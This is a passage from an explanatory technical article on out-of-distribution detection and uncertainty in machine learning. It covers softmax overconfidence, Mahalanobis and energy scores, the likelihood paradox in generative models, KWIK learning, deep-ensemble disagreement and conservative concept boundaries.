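2. Take an input x and multiply it by a growing number α. Because there are finitely many regions, αx eventually enters one that it never leaves.
3. Inside that region, each class's score changes at a constant rate as α grows. Unless two classes tie for the fastest rate, the gap between the top class and the others grows without limit.
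4. The probabilities depend only on those gaps, so the top class's probability approaches 1.

For example, suppose two classes have raw scores of 2α and α + 3. At α = 3 the scores are equal and each class gets 50%. At α = 13 the gap is 10, and the first class gets 99.995%. No fixed adjustment of the output solves the problem. Temperature scaling with T = 10 would lower the first class's probability at α = 13 to 73%, but at α = 103 it would be back at 99.995%.

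The theorem requires inputs that can grow without limit, so it does not apply directly to images, whose pixel values are bounded, as Hein and colleagues acknowledge. They also show that a radial basis function network avoids the problem. Each training example contributes to the network's scores by an amount that shrinks rapidly with distance, so an input far from all of them gets scores near zero and a probability of about 1/K for each of K classes. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) gives ReLU networks a comparable guarantee by adding an extra class that comes to dominate far from the data. Both guarantees are about very distant inputs, so they may not help when a classifier trained on dogs is shown a raccoon.

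### Four ways to score an input

Most detectors don't change the trained classifier. They calculate a score for each input and compare it with a threshold. In the versions below, a higher score means the input looks more familiar. The classifier's raw score for class c is z_c, and the input's features, h, are the activations in the layer just before the raw scores.

- Maximum softmax probability, which Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel proposed as a baseline in 2016, is the probability of the top class: max_c p(c | x).
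- The energy score is log Σ_c exp(z_c). It keeps information that the probabilities discard. Raw scores of 10 and 5 give the top class 99.3%, and so do 5 and 0, but the energy scores are about 10 and 5.
- The Mahalanobis score is −min_c (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c), where μ_c is the average of the features in class c and Σ is their covariance, which records how much they vary within a class and how they vary together.
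- The nearest-neighbour score is −‖h − h_k‖, where h_k is the k-th closest training example in feature space.

A classifier with two features shows how the Mahalanobis score works. Cats centre on (0, 0) and dogs on (10, 0). Within each class, the first feature has a variance of 4 and the second 0.25, and they vary independently. The last column of the table assumes that both classes are equally common and follow bell curves.

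| Input | Squared distance to cats | Squared distance to dogs | Mahalanobis score | Probability of "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0) | 16/4 = 4 | 36/4 = 9 | −4 | 92% |
| (0, 2) | 4/0.25 = 16 | 100/4 + 4/0.25 = 41 | −16 | 99.9996% |

About 95% of cats have a squared distance below 6. A threshold of −6 therefore accepts the first input as familiar and flags the second, which is four standard deviations away from any ordinary cat or dog in its second feature. The probabilities rank the two inputs in the opposite order. The second feature cancels out of the probability calculation because it does not help to separate cats from dogs.

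Researchers often compare detectors by setting each one's threshold so that 95% of familiar inputs pass, then measuring the share of unfamiliar inputs that also pass. They call this share the false positive rate at 95%, or FPR@95. A detector that scored inputs at random would have an FPR@95 of 95%.

### Why density models failed

A more direct approach is to learn the probability density p(x) of the training data and flag inputs where it is low. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* with three kinds of generative model, which learn to produce data like their training data. They trained the models on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of things such as dogs, trucks and horses. The models gave higher likelihood to SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, than to CIFAR-10. According to *Approximations to the Fisher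 Information Metric of Deep Generative Models* (2024), house numbers score higher whatever data the model was trained on. However, sampling from a model trained on CIFAR-10 does not produce house numbers.

One explanation is that house numbers are simpler. If data come from a source q, the average log-likelihood that a model p gives them is

−H(q) − KL(q‖p),

where H(q) is the entropy of the source, a measure of how varied its data are, and KL(q‖p) measures how badly the model fits them. Suppose the training images have an entropy of 5 bits and the model fits them perfectly, so they average −5. If house numbers have an entropy of 2 bits and a misfit of 1, they average −3 and come out ahead. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) describes the failure as especially likely when the new data are simpler than the training set. It fits this account that likelihood closely follows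 how far an ordinary compression program can shrink an image. But *Resultant* (2024) points out that complexity can't explain failures between two sets of similar complexity.

A year after their first paper, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, proposed flagging inputs whose likelihood is either unusually high or unusually low. High density alone doesn't make an input typical. In a bell curve with 3,072 dimensions, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 picture, the density at the centre is about e^1536 times that of an ordinary sample. But there is so much more volume further out that practically every sample lies about 55 standard deviations from the centre. Their test caught several of the difficult cases.

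*A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) also explains how a region can have high density and still almost never produce a sample. Simple images can lie close to a thin surface with few dimensions, where the density is high but the volume is so small that the region contains almost no probability. The paper's detector estimates the local number of dimensions along with the likelihood. These explanations overlap and are mostly compatible.

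Even a perfect density model might not be enough. In their critique of detection methods, Li, Lu and colleagues point out that the useful quantity is the ratio of two densities, p(x | unfamiliar)/p(x), and the training data supply only one of them. Suppose familiar numbers follow a bell curve centred on 0 and unfamiliar ones follow a bell curve centred on 2. A model centred on 0 fits the familiar numbers best. A model centred far to the left fits them badly but detects unfamiliar numbers better, because it gives larger numbers lower densities. Typicality has the same problem, since it depends on what one measures. The centre of the 3,072-dimensional bell curve is very unusual if one measures distance from the centre, but ordinary if one measures the average of the coordinates.

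Some repairs supply a stand-in for the missing density. *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (2024) lists several, including background statistics, a compression program and a general model of images. Each builds in a guess about what unfamiliar inputs look like. Kim (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, instead distorts inputs more strongly the less they resemble stored training examples, which puts the likelihoods in the expected order. The order stays correct even when the model receives noise in place of the input, which suggests that the detection depends mostly on the comparison with stored examples.

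### The case against detectors built on classifiers

Li and colleagues mainly criticize the scores in the list above, because a classifier learns features that separate its own classes, and its training doesn't reward features that would separate those classes from everything else. They trained a network on the airplanes, cats and trucks in CIFAR-10, and it reached 95% accuracy. When they tested it on dogs, the features overlapped almost entirely with those of cats, and the Mahalanobis score distinguished dogs from familiar inputs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. The tank network would fail in the same way if brightness were the only feature it had kept. A Soviet tank under cloud would have the same features as the American tanks, so any distance in feature space would place it close to the training data.

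Larger networks keep more information. Li and colleagues measured how much by training an "oracle", a linear classifier trained on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, an advantage no real detector has. They used networks trained on ImageNet-1k, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and tested them on ImageNet-OOD, a set of images from other classes. Even with the largest model they tried, which was trained on 142 million images, the oracle's AUROC was below 0.95, where 1 is perfect. They call this error irreducible, which is a little strong because a more flexible oracle might find differences that a linear one misses.

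The gap between the oracle and real detectors is harder to dismiss. When the researchers kept only the directions in feature space that best separated the two sets, the Mahalanobis score improved by more than 10 percentage points on average. But directions chosen for one unfamiliar set made detection worse on others. The features often contained the information needed to detect unfamiliar inputs, but finding it required examples of those inputs.

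Scores based on probabilities measure uncertainty about the label, so they can be similar for ambiguous and unfamiliar images. ImageNet photographs that show several objects are familiar but ambiguous, and these scores separated them from images of new classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6. The networks also labelled pictures of striped textures, which belong to no ImageNet class, about as confidently as ordinary photographs. Across 14 models and three sets of unfamiliar images, maximum softmax probability accepted 66.5% of the unfamiliar images on average when the threshold was set to accept 95% of familiar ones.

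Li and colleagues also tested a language model that classifies whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. At the same setting, the scores let through at least 95% of sentence pairs based on image captions and 83% to 88% of pairs adapted from a question-answering set. The caption result doesn't necessarily mean the scores failed, because those pairs call for the same three labels, and high confidence is justified if the model still labels them correctly.

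### What defenders can reply

If detectors only measured doubt about labels, they would confuse unfamiliar images with familiar ones that the network gets wrong. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tested this with 21 detectors on 56 versions of one network, each trained differently. The table shows average AUROCs for three of the detectors. GRAM uses statistics from layers throughout the network.

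| Detector | Unfamiliar images against correctly classified ones | Unfamiliar images against misclassified ones | Correct against misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.907 | 0.677 | 0.848 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.891 | 0.840 | 0.632 |
| GRAM | 0.897 | 0.897 | 0.500 |

GRAM's scores don't indicate whether the network is right, yet they separate unfamiliar images equally well from those the network classifies correctly and those it gets wrong. So at least some detectors do measure unfamiliarity. However, the averages include easy cases such as handwritten digits, and a good average doesn't help when a new class has the same features as an old one. Krumpl and colleagues also found that no detector was best for every network. Training methods that raised accuracy above the standard level tended to make detection slightly worse.

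Some failures have more ordinary causes. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein) traces much of the Mahalanobis score's inconsistency to large differences in the length of feature vectors, and reduces the inconsistency by rescaling every vector to length one. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) investigates a detector that scored 0.326 on scanned documents, well below chance. The test treated memos as the unfamiliar class, but the network had trained on memos, so the detector correctly scored them as familiar. Retraining the network without memos raised the score to 0.911.

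Yet Balachandran's results also support the critics. In 19 settings without this mistake, a classifier trained on examples of both kinds separated them with AUROCs between 0.87 and 1.00, and no detector without such examples matched it. The evidence suggests that a network's features often contain signs of unfamiliarity that a general-purpose distance misses.

### Near and far

How well detection works depends mostly on how similar the new inputs are to the old ones. OpenOOD, the standard benchmark, separates "far" sets from "near" sets. For ImageNet, *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) lists textures and pictures of plants and animals among the far sets, and two collections of closely related classes, SSB-hard and NINCO, as the near ones. In *RankOOD*'s (2025) results table, maximum softmax probability failed to flag 35% of far images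 and 55% of near ones. A newer method in *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026), which uses a model trained on images with captions, failed to flag 18% of textures and 61% of NINCO. The same method told handwritten digits from small colour photographs almost perfectly.

The hardest of the recent image tests comes from mistakes in ImageNet. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) collected 655 photographs from ImageNet's validation set that belong to none of its 1,000 classes. One shows a Denison barb, a freshwater fish, labelled "electric ray". The table gives results for EVA02-L, the most accurate classifier they tested, with the best of 21 detectors for each set.

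| Unfamiliar images | Share let through at the 95% setting |
|---|---|
| iNaturalist plants | 1.2% |
| NINCO | 16.9% |
| ImageNet-OOD | 18.8% |
| Textures | 21.2% |
| SSB-hard | 33.1% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 65.0% |

These figures overstate how well the detectors would work in practice, since a user could not know in advance which one would do best. But people had already mistaken the Fi-ImageNet-1k photographs for known classes, so these photographs are harder to recognize as new than those of a typical new object.

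Rozumnyi and colleagues then tried models that compare an image with written names. They gave each model the 1,000 known names and a list of other names, and scored each image by the share of its total similarity that went to the known names. The best result was 51% (lower is better) when the other names were close relatives of each class, written by a language model. It fell to 6% when they were the true names of the 522 things in the photographs. The features were good enough to tell these things apart from the known classes, but the detector lacked a list of what else might be there.

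Detection can be far worse outside photography. In *MOOD* (2026), a benchmark for predicting the properties of materials, detectors that included Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour scores missed 93% to 95% of unfamiliar cases overall, about as many as a random score would miss.

### When the training data are most of the web

The ImageNet-OOD figure in the table above is problematic because its images come from ImageNet-21k, a larger collection that EVA02-L trained on before it specialised in the 1,000 classes. Li and colleagues found that detection improved sharply for models with that history. "Unfamiliar" here means outside those 1,000 classes, not outside everything the model has seen.

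The problem is greater for models trained on much of the web. A picture of a Soviet tank under cloud is out-of-distribution for the network in the parable, but a web-trained model has probably seen many such pictures. *LAION-C* (2025) argues that existing test sets are often no longer out-of-distribution for such models, and replaces them with six hand-designed distortions. *OODBench* (2026) estimates how far its test categories overlap with the training data of open-source models and concludes, with 95% confidence, that the overlap is at most 5% for at least 90% of them. Outsiders can make that check only if developers disclose their training data. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) avoids the problem by training a small language model from scratch on simple stories without typos, then adding typos to the test stories.

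A situation can also be new without containing new words or pictures. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that a model can look robust because a benchmark resembles its pretraining data, and still fail when the goals, the form of the interaction or the hidden assumptions change. A measure of distance between texts may not detect any of these changes.

A developer can still define "familiar" relative to a narrower task. *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* compares the likelihood of a text under a model fine-tuned for a task with its likelihood under the original model. It uses the second likelihood as a substitute for the density of unfamiliar text, which is unknown. For a model fine-tuned to answer questions about train tickets, this comparison could flag a question about divorce law, even though the original model was trained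 on a lot of text about divorce. The comparison would show that the question was outside the task, but not whether the model could answer it correctly.

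## Disagreement among explanations that fit the data

Another way to find the knowledge boundary is to look for cases where two rules that both fit the evidence give different answers. Such a case is unsupported, however ordinary it looks. The shape and brightness rules give different answers for a Soviet tank under cloud, so that case is unsupported even if a distance measure classes it as familiar.

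Conversely, the data can fully determine the answer for an unfamiliar input. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) gives an example about choosing a route, in which the cost of each road is a weighted sum of its three features. The system knows the features but not the weights. It has used a road with features (1, 1, 1), which cost 3, and one with features (1, 0, 0), which cost 1. A road with features (0, 1, 1) must then cost 3 − 1 = 2 whatever the weights are, even if the system has never used one like it. A road with features (0, 0, 1) could cost anything, so the system still has something to learn from it. A system that guessed a weight of 1 for every feature would also fit the data, but in the paper's example it would keep taking a route that costs 13 and never discover the one that costs 12.

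### Learning without being wrong

Li, Littman and Walsh built a theory of learning on this idea and called it KWIK, for "knows what it knows". It starts from a hypothesis class, the set of rules that the learner is able to consider, and assumes that the true rule is one of them. Learning then repeats four steps:

1. An adversary picks an input, and may pick whichever one causes the most trouble.
2. The learner gives an answer or returns the symbol ⊥, meaning "I don't know".
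3. If it gives a wrong answer, it fails the whole run. For numerical answers, "wrong" means off by more than a tolerance ε.
4. If it returned ⊥, it sees the correct answer, or a noisy observation of it.

The learner's chance of failing a run must be at most a small number δ, and there must be a limit on how often it returns ⊥. Without that limit, a learner could pass by always abstaining.

If the hypothesis class is finite and the observations have no noise, the enumeration algorithm meets these conditions. The learner keeps a version space, the set of rules that still fit everything it has seen. If every rule in the version space predicts the same answer for an input, the learner gives that answer. Otherwise it abstains, sees the correct answer and deletes the rules that got it wrong. Each abstention deletes at least one rule and never the true one, so a learner that starts with |H| rules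 abstains at most |H| − 1 times. With only the shape and brightness rules, the tank classifier would abstain on the first cloudy Soviet tank, delete the brightness rule and answer everything from then on.

Li, Littman and Walsh's own example is a bar. One patron is an instigator, who causes a fight whenever he is there, and another is a peacemaker, who prevents any fight when he is there. The owner wants to predict whether a group will fight but doesn't know who has which role. With three patrons, A, B and C, there are six possible rules:

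| Instigator | Peacemaker | {A, B} | {A, B, C} | {A, C} | {A} |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | No fight | No fight | Fight | Fight |
| A | C | Fight | No fight | No fight | Fight |
| B | A | No fight | No fight | No fight | No fight |
| B | C | Fight | No fight | No fight | No fight |
| C | A | No fight | No fight | No fight | No fight |
| C | B | No fight | No fight | Fight | No fight |

Suppose the first group to come in is {A, B}. The rules make different predictions, so the learner abstains. A fight then breaks out, which leaves only the two rules with C as the peacemaker. The learner could already answer {A, B, C}, and it can now answer {A, C} too. It still has to abstain on {A}, because either A or B could be the instigator. With 100 patrons there are 9,900 rules, so the learner abstains at most 9,899 times, although there are about 10³⁰ possible groups.

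The framework can also handle chance. To learn how often a coin of unknown bias lands heads, the learner abstains on the first (1/2ε²) ln(2/δ) tosses, where ε is the allowed error and δ is the allowed probability of exceeding it, and then reports the share of heads it saw. An estimate within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence takes 738 tosses. If the coin is fair, the learner then answers "about 50%" and no longer needs to abstain.

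### The price of making no mistakes

For some simple kinds of rule, a learner that may never be wrong has to abstain many times. Suppose one of the 2ⁿ possible n-digit binary codes opens a lock, and the learner has to predict whether each code will work. *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* (Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, 2010) uses an equivalent example. A learner that may guess can say "no" until the right code comes up, and makes only one mistake. A KWIK learner, which may never be wrong, has to abstain on every new code until it has seen the right one or ruled out all the others. With 20 digits, that can take 1,048,575 abstentions.

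The same problem arises with conjunctions, rules such as "the machine runs if switches 1, 4 and 7 are all on". With n variables, a learner that guesses "no" when unsure makes at most n + 1 mistakes, but Li, Littman and Walsh note that a KWIK learner may need on the order of 2^(n/2) abstentions. For 40 variables, the guessing learner makes at most 41 mistakes, while the KWIK learner may abstain roughly a million times.

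Allowing one mistake greatly reduces the number of abstentions needed. Suppose there are 10,000 rules. In Sayedi and colleagues' method, the learner counts how many rules predict each answer. If fewer than 100 rules are in the minority, it goes with the majority, and otherwise it abstains. Each abstention eliminates at least 100 rules, so the learner abstains at most 100 times before its first mistake. A mistake leaves fewer than 100 rules, and the learner then abstains whenever those rules disagree, which happens fewer than 100 times. Adjusting the cut-off as the learner proceeds lowers the total from about 200 abstentions to about √(2|H|), or 141, where |H| is the number of rules. If k mistakes are allowed, the limit is (k + 1)|H|^(1/(k+1)).

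| Mistakes allowed | Abstentions needed at most |
|---|---|
| 0 | 9,999 |
| 1 | About 141 |
| 3 | 40 |
| 14 | 0 |

Sayedi and colleagues also study rules such as "the alarm sounds if any of these switches is on". Their learner predicts an alarm when at least two switches whose relevance is still unknown are on, and abstains when only one is. Each wrong prediction of an alarm shows that at least two switches are irrelevant, and each abstention settles whether one switch matters, so with n switches the total number of mistakes and abstentions is at most n. They point out that results for these rules carry over to conjunctions. The exponential number of abstentions therefore comes from forbidding mistakes altogether, and a designer who can tolerate a few mistakes can avoid most of the abstentions.

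### When the true rule is missing

The KWIK guarantee depends on realizability, the assumption that the true rule is in the hypothesis class. Suppose the bar has no instigator and no peacemaker, and A and B are peaceful alone but fight whenever they meet. The learner abstains on {A, B}, sees a fight and keeps the two rules in which C is the peacemaker. It then abstains on {A}, sees no fight and concludes that B is the instigator. When B comes in alone, the learner wrongly predicts a fight. With only one rule left, it will never abstain again, and it sees correct answers only when it abstains, so it will never discover the error.

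A larger hypothesis class is more likely to contain the true rule, but the rules in it that fit the data will agree less often. If the class contains every possible rule, the learner has to abstain on everything it hasn't seen, so it can only memorise. The learner can use the version space to find which cases are unsettled given the chosen class, but not to check whether the class was a good choice.

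In the 2016 talk *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute doubts that realizability could hold for a system acting in the real world, because "your hypotheses need to fit in your head" and the universe doesn't fit there. Li, Littman and Walsh left learning without realizability as an open problem. In *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning* (2011), Szita and Szepesvári allow the best available rule to be slightly wrong, and find that learning can become substantially slower even in simple problems. According to Taylor and colleagues, the number of labels a person must supply in this case may grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, even if all the rules are linear.

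In a talk, Taylor suggested a weaker assumption, called a "grain of truth". Let P be the correct starting probabilities for the possible rules and Q the ones the system uses. The assumption is that Q(f) ≥ P(f)/k for every rule f. With k = 100, a rule whose correct probability is 20% must get at least 0.2%. The system may be badly wrong about which rules are likely, as long as it doesn't underestimate any rule's probability by more than a factor of k. Taylor reported early results suggesting that, in at least some settings, a system could do well and avoid catastrophic behaviour under this assumption. The system must still give some weight to the true rule.

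### Noticing the ambiguity that matters

Taylor and colleagues call this problem inductive ambiguity identification. A system should notice when its training data leave a case open, and ask its user only when necessary. They regard the problem as part of AI alignment, the work of making AI systems act as their operators intend. Human values are too complex to write down, so a system would have to learn them from examples of good and bad outcomes, and those examples may not settle whether a new outcome is good. A method that is right 95% of the time would not be enough if a single error could do great harm.

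They also want a system that can cope when its inputs change in response to its behaviour. If the Soviets learned that the classifier was in use, they might disguise their tanks as American ones, and the new photographs would not come from the same source as the training data. KWIK suits this case because its guarantee covers inputs that an adversary chooses.

In active learning, a system picks examples for people to label, but picking useful ones can be hard. A tank classifier might ask about an American tank in sunshine, and the answer would rule out brightness. But the Arbital article *Identifying ambiguous inductions* describes how such questions could go wrong. If the classifier has already settled on brightness, it may show the user meaningless pictures of medium brightness to find exactly where the boundary lies. When the user says that none of them are tanks, the classifier concludes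 that only very bright pictures count, so it refines the wrong concept. The article proposes that a system should notice that the user could have had more than one concept in mind. One method it suggests is to block the concept that the system has already learned, train again and see whether a different concept also fits.

A commenter on the article objects that a fairly capable system could predict what a person would say about each of two proposed labels, so the problem would be getting the system to care about the answer. Another replies that a system can't rely on such predictions while it is still learning by induction what a "user" is or wants. The objection is strong for a system that already understands people well, but such a system would still need a reason to look for a second interpretation.

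### Networks in place of rules

A neural network with millions of weights has too many settings to check each one against the data, so a Bayesian neural network starts with a probability distribution over the possible settings. It updates the distribution on the training data and averages the predictions of all the settings that remain plausible. If some plausible settings relied on brightness and others on shape, their predictions for a Soviet tank photographed on a cloudy day would conflict. Taylor and colleagues note that the method works only if the model has the right variables, such as one for how much light matters, which is difficult to arrange in practice.

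The exact calculation is infeasible for large networks, so researchers compare a small number of networks. There are two common ways to get them:

- Dropout sampling. Developers often train a network with some of its units randomly switched off. Yarin Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani proposed in 2016 to keep doing this after training. The same input then goes through the network several times, with different units off each time, and the variation in the outputs serves as the measure of uncertainty.
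- Deep ensembles, which Balaji Lakshminarayanan and colleagues proposed in 2017. Developers train the same kind of network several times from different random starting weights and compare the results.

*Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) explains that ensembles often do better than dropout because separately trained networks reach distinct solutions, while dropout explores variations on a single one. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) finds that deep ensembles and their extensions still set the standard for the quality of uncertainty estimates.

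The usual measure of disagreement is

disagreement = H(average prediction) − average of H(each prediction),

where H is entropy. For a yes-or-no question, a model that gives "yes" a probability of p has an entropy of

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits.

This is 1 bit when p is 0.5, and 0 when the model is certain. The difference is the mutual information between the answer and the identity of the model, or how much knowing the model would help to predict the answer. Researchers commonly treat the first term as total uncertainty, the second as aleatoric uncertainty and the difference as epistemic uncertainty. Here are three cases with two models:

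| Probabilities of "yes" | Total uncertainty | Average uncertainty of each model | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 1 bit | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.47 bits | 0.47 bits | 0 |

The average prediction is 50% in both of the first two cases, so a threshold on that average would not distinguish them. But in the first case each model is fairly confident and at least one must be badly wrong, while in the second both models predict about 50%. In the third case, the data may settle the question fairly well, or the models may be two tank networks that have both learned brightness.

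### Members that share a shortcut

Two networks with different starting weights may still learn the same rule. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, point out that each member of an ensemble still favours simple features, so all of them may rely on the same one. In their medical example, many chest X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung show the thin drain that doctors use to treat it, and a classifier can learn to detect the drain. An ensemble of such classifiers might agree that an untreated patient with a collapsed lung is healthy.

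The DivDis method trains a network with several output heads, each of which must label the training data correctly. Training also pushes the heads' predictions towards statistical independence on unlabelled inputs from the new setting. Rewarding opposite answers would not be enough, because two heads could always contradict each other while using the same feature. Suppose the training photographs show cows on grass and camels on sand. One head may learn to recognise the animal and another the background, and they will then disagree about a cow on sand. A person then labels a few of the inputs on which the heads disagree most, and the system keeps the head that labels them most accurately.

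Lee and colleagues tested this on data in which a shortcut predicted the label perfectly, as brightness does in the tank story. DivDis used four labels from the new setting and beat two methods that fine-tuned a network on 128 labels. This is good evidence that a network can find the second explanation if its training rewards it for doing so. But the method needs unlabelled examples from the new setting, so the developer of the tank classifier would already need photographs of Soviet tanks under cloud. It also can't find an explanation that none of its heads can learn.

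Without such pressure, ensemble members vary much more in some fields than in others. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy, 2026) tested ensembles of networks that process graphs, such as molecules or road maps. In well-known image tests, an ensemble gives the correct labels about 20% more likelihood than a single network does. In the paper's graph classification tasks, the gain was below 1%, because the members made nearly identical predictions. Using ten members instead of five made almost no difference, and the gains were no better on data from a different source.

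Their worst case was a map of traffic speeds. The ensemble's uncertainty was low everywhere and sometimes rose where it had training data. The ensemble scored worse than a baseline that ignored the map and predicted the same bell curve for every road. A Gaussian process, a statistical method that works from how closely connected two places are, was less certain further from the data and scored best. A form of distance worked better than disagreement on this task because traffic speeds vary smoothly along roads and the map had no other useful information.

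Lack of variety is a particular problem for models that start from a shared pretrained network, as most current systems do. *Asymmetric Duos* (2025) reports that networks fine-tuned from the same starting point tend to settle on similar solutions. Training several large models from scratch would avoid this but take several times as much compute. Methods that use less compute may lose the variety that makes an ensemble useful. In the tests in *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, BatchEnsemble, whose members share most of their weights, had low epistemic uncertainty and behaved much like one network. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026) notes that highly correlated members give narrow estimates of uncertainty even if their shared prediction is wrong.

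### Less disagreement in larger networks

Disagreement also tends to shrink as networks grow. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (Kirsch, 2024) calls this "epistemic uncertainty collapse" and suggests that a large network already works like an ensemble inside. Suppose one model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.1, and a developer averages them into a system that reports 0.5. A second system built from a similar pair also reports 0.5. The two systems agree perfectly, even though the models inside each one disagree by 0.53 bits.

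Kirsch showed the effect directly with 24 image networks trained on CIFAR-10. As he averaged them in larger groups, the disagreement between groups about photographs of house numbers faded away and became slightly less useful for telling those photographs from familiar ones. Single networks followed a similar pattern as they became wider, except that they got slightly better at detecting unfamiliar images. Kirsch recovered some of the lost disagreement by splitting large networks into different sub-models, which supports the explanation, but he accepts that there may be others.

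Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition*, found that part of the effect comes from the formula. Suppose one of two models is certain of "yes" and the other gives "no" a probability of 1%. The total uncertainty is 0.045 bits, but only 0.005 bits, or 11%, count as disagreement. The formula attributes the other 89% to chance, even though one of the models is certain. They prove that, for two models and a yes-or-no question, no other pair of predictions with the same total uncertainty has a larger share of disagreement. Larger networks make more of these near-certain predictions, so the measured share of epistemic uncertainty falls. Adding models to the ensemble reduces the problem.

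The experiments used networks with 4 million to 41 million weights. The epistemic share fell to about 20% in the largest, even as accuracy and the detection of unfamiliar classes improved. Less disagreement therefore doesn't show that a larger network has fewer gaps in what it knows, and a threshold chosen for one network size may be wrong for another. Ranking inputs by disagreement can still be useful even when the amounts are misleading.

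### Whether the measure separates ignorance from chance

Christensen and colleagues found that the aleatoric part of the formula was often better than the epistemic part at detecting unfamiliar classes, although the epistemic part should be better if the two measured different things. They also cite earlier work in which the two parts were strongly correlated across many methods, and image segmentation work in which "epistemic" measures picked up disagreement among the people who labelled the images.

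There are objections in principle as well. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) summarises a 2023 proof that mutual information is not highest under complete ignorance. Suppose a system knows nothing about a coin and considers every chance of heads from 0 to 1 equally likely. By this measure, its epistemic uncertainty about the next toss is about 0.28 bits. If it knew that the coin had either two heads or two tails, but not which, it would know much more about the coin, yet the figure would rise to 1 bit. The paper also cites a finding that existing estimates of epistemic uncertainty become nearly random when a substantial part of the variation in the data is due to chance.

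Disagreement can still be useful despite these results. Kirsch defends mutual information as an estimate of how much could be learned from another observation. By that standard, it handles the coin example correctly, because one toss would settle everything about the coin that is either two-headed or two-tailed and very little about the other. Mutual information is well suited to choosing which example to have labelled next, but it is less suited to measuring how much a system doesn't know and, as Young proved, it can't also match the textbook definition of epistemic uncertainty.

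### Uncertainty around a single trained network

Several researchers have tried to avoid the cost of training many networks. Edeling and Coveney (2026), in *Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces*, start from one trained network and treat small changes to its weights as alternatives. They look for the few combinations of weights to which the network's fit to the data is most sensitive, and vary only those. If λ measures how sharply the error rises along one such combination, the variance they allow is

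σ² = 1/(βλ + 1/σ₀²),

where σ₀² is the variance before seeing any data and β sets how much the data count. In the standard Bayesian calculation, β grows with the number of training examples, so the variation along these combinations shrinks towards zero. Edeling and Coveney keep β fixed instead.

They added combinations until the network's 90% intervals contained at least 90% of a set of held-out measurements. On a noisy curve with 50 training points, their version needed two combinations, compared with 31 for the standard one. When they predicted the strength of concrete with a network of about a million weights, their version needed three. The standard one covered only about 60% of the measurements even with 50 combinations. Their version gives useful error bars with little computation, but it succeeds partly because they chose the number of combinations to fit measurements from the same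 source.

The results were less encouraging for a network of 1.6 million weights that writes chemical formulas one symbol at a time. Unchanged, it produced 8,692 valid molecules out of 10,000. The number fell to 6,863 when Edeling and Coveney varied one combination of weights and to 4,435 when they varied three, so many of the alternative networks were worse at the task. They leave fine-tuned language models to future work, but mention Laplace-LoRA, an earlier method that varies only the weights added in fine-tuning and makes such models better calibrated. Highfield (2026), in *How Science Works*, cautions that nobody has yet shown that Edeling and Coveney's method can detect a chatbot's hallucinations.

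Even if the method worked on much larger networks, it would explore only small variations on one solution. Small changes to a tank network that relies on brightness would mostly produce other networks that rely on brightness, and these would agree about how to classify a Soviet tank under cloud.

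## Keeping concepts narrow, or extending them to new cases

A system that only sorts pictures can pass the ones it can't settle to a person, but one that makes things or carries out plans also needs a working concept of its goal. Its examples won't settle everything the concept might cover. Some researchers would keep the concept narrow, excluding anything unlike the examples. Others want the system to work out how to extend the concept, because a system that relies only on its old examples becomes less useful as the world changes.

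### Simple but narrow

Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary* introduces the narrow approach with a guessing game. Someone has a set of numbers in mind, and tells you that 3, 5, 13 and 19 are in it and that 4, 14 and 28 are not. At least four rules fit:

| Rule | How many numbers it includes | 7 | 9 | 21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd | Infinitely many | In | In | In |
| Odd, from 3 to 19 | 9 | In | In | Out |
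| Prime, from 3 to 19 | 7 | In | Out | Out |
| Only 3, 5, 13 and 19 | 4 | Out | Out | Out |

A learner that prefers simple rules would choose "odd", and would then accept −1 and 9^999, which are nothing like the examples. A conservative concept is a simple rule that fits the positive examples and includes as little else as possible. Either of the middle two rules qualifies. The last rule is the narrowest, but it isn't simple, and a system that has to come up with a new member of the set can't use it.

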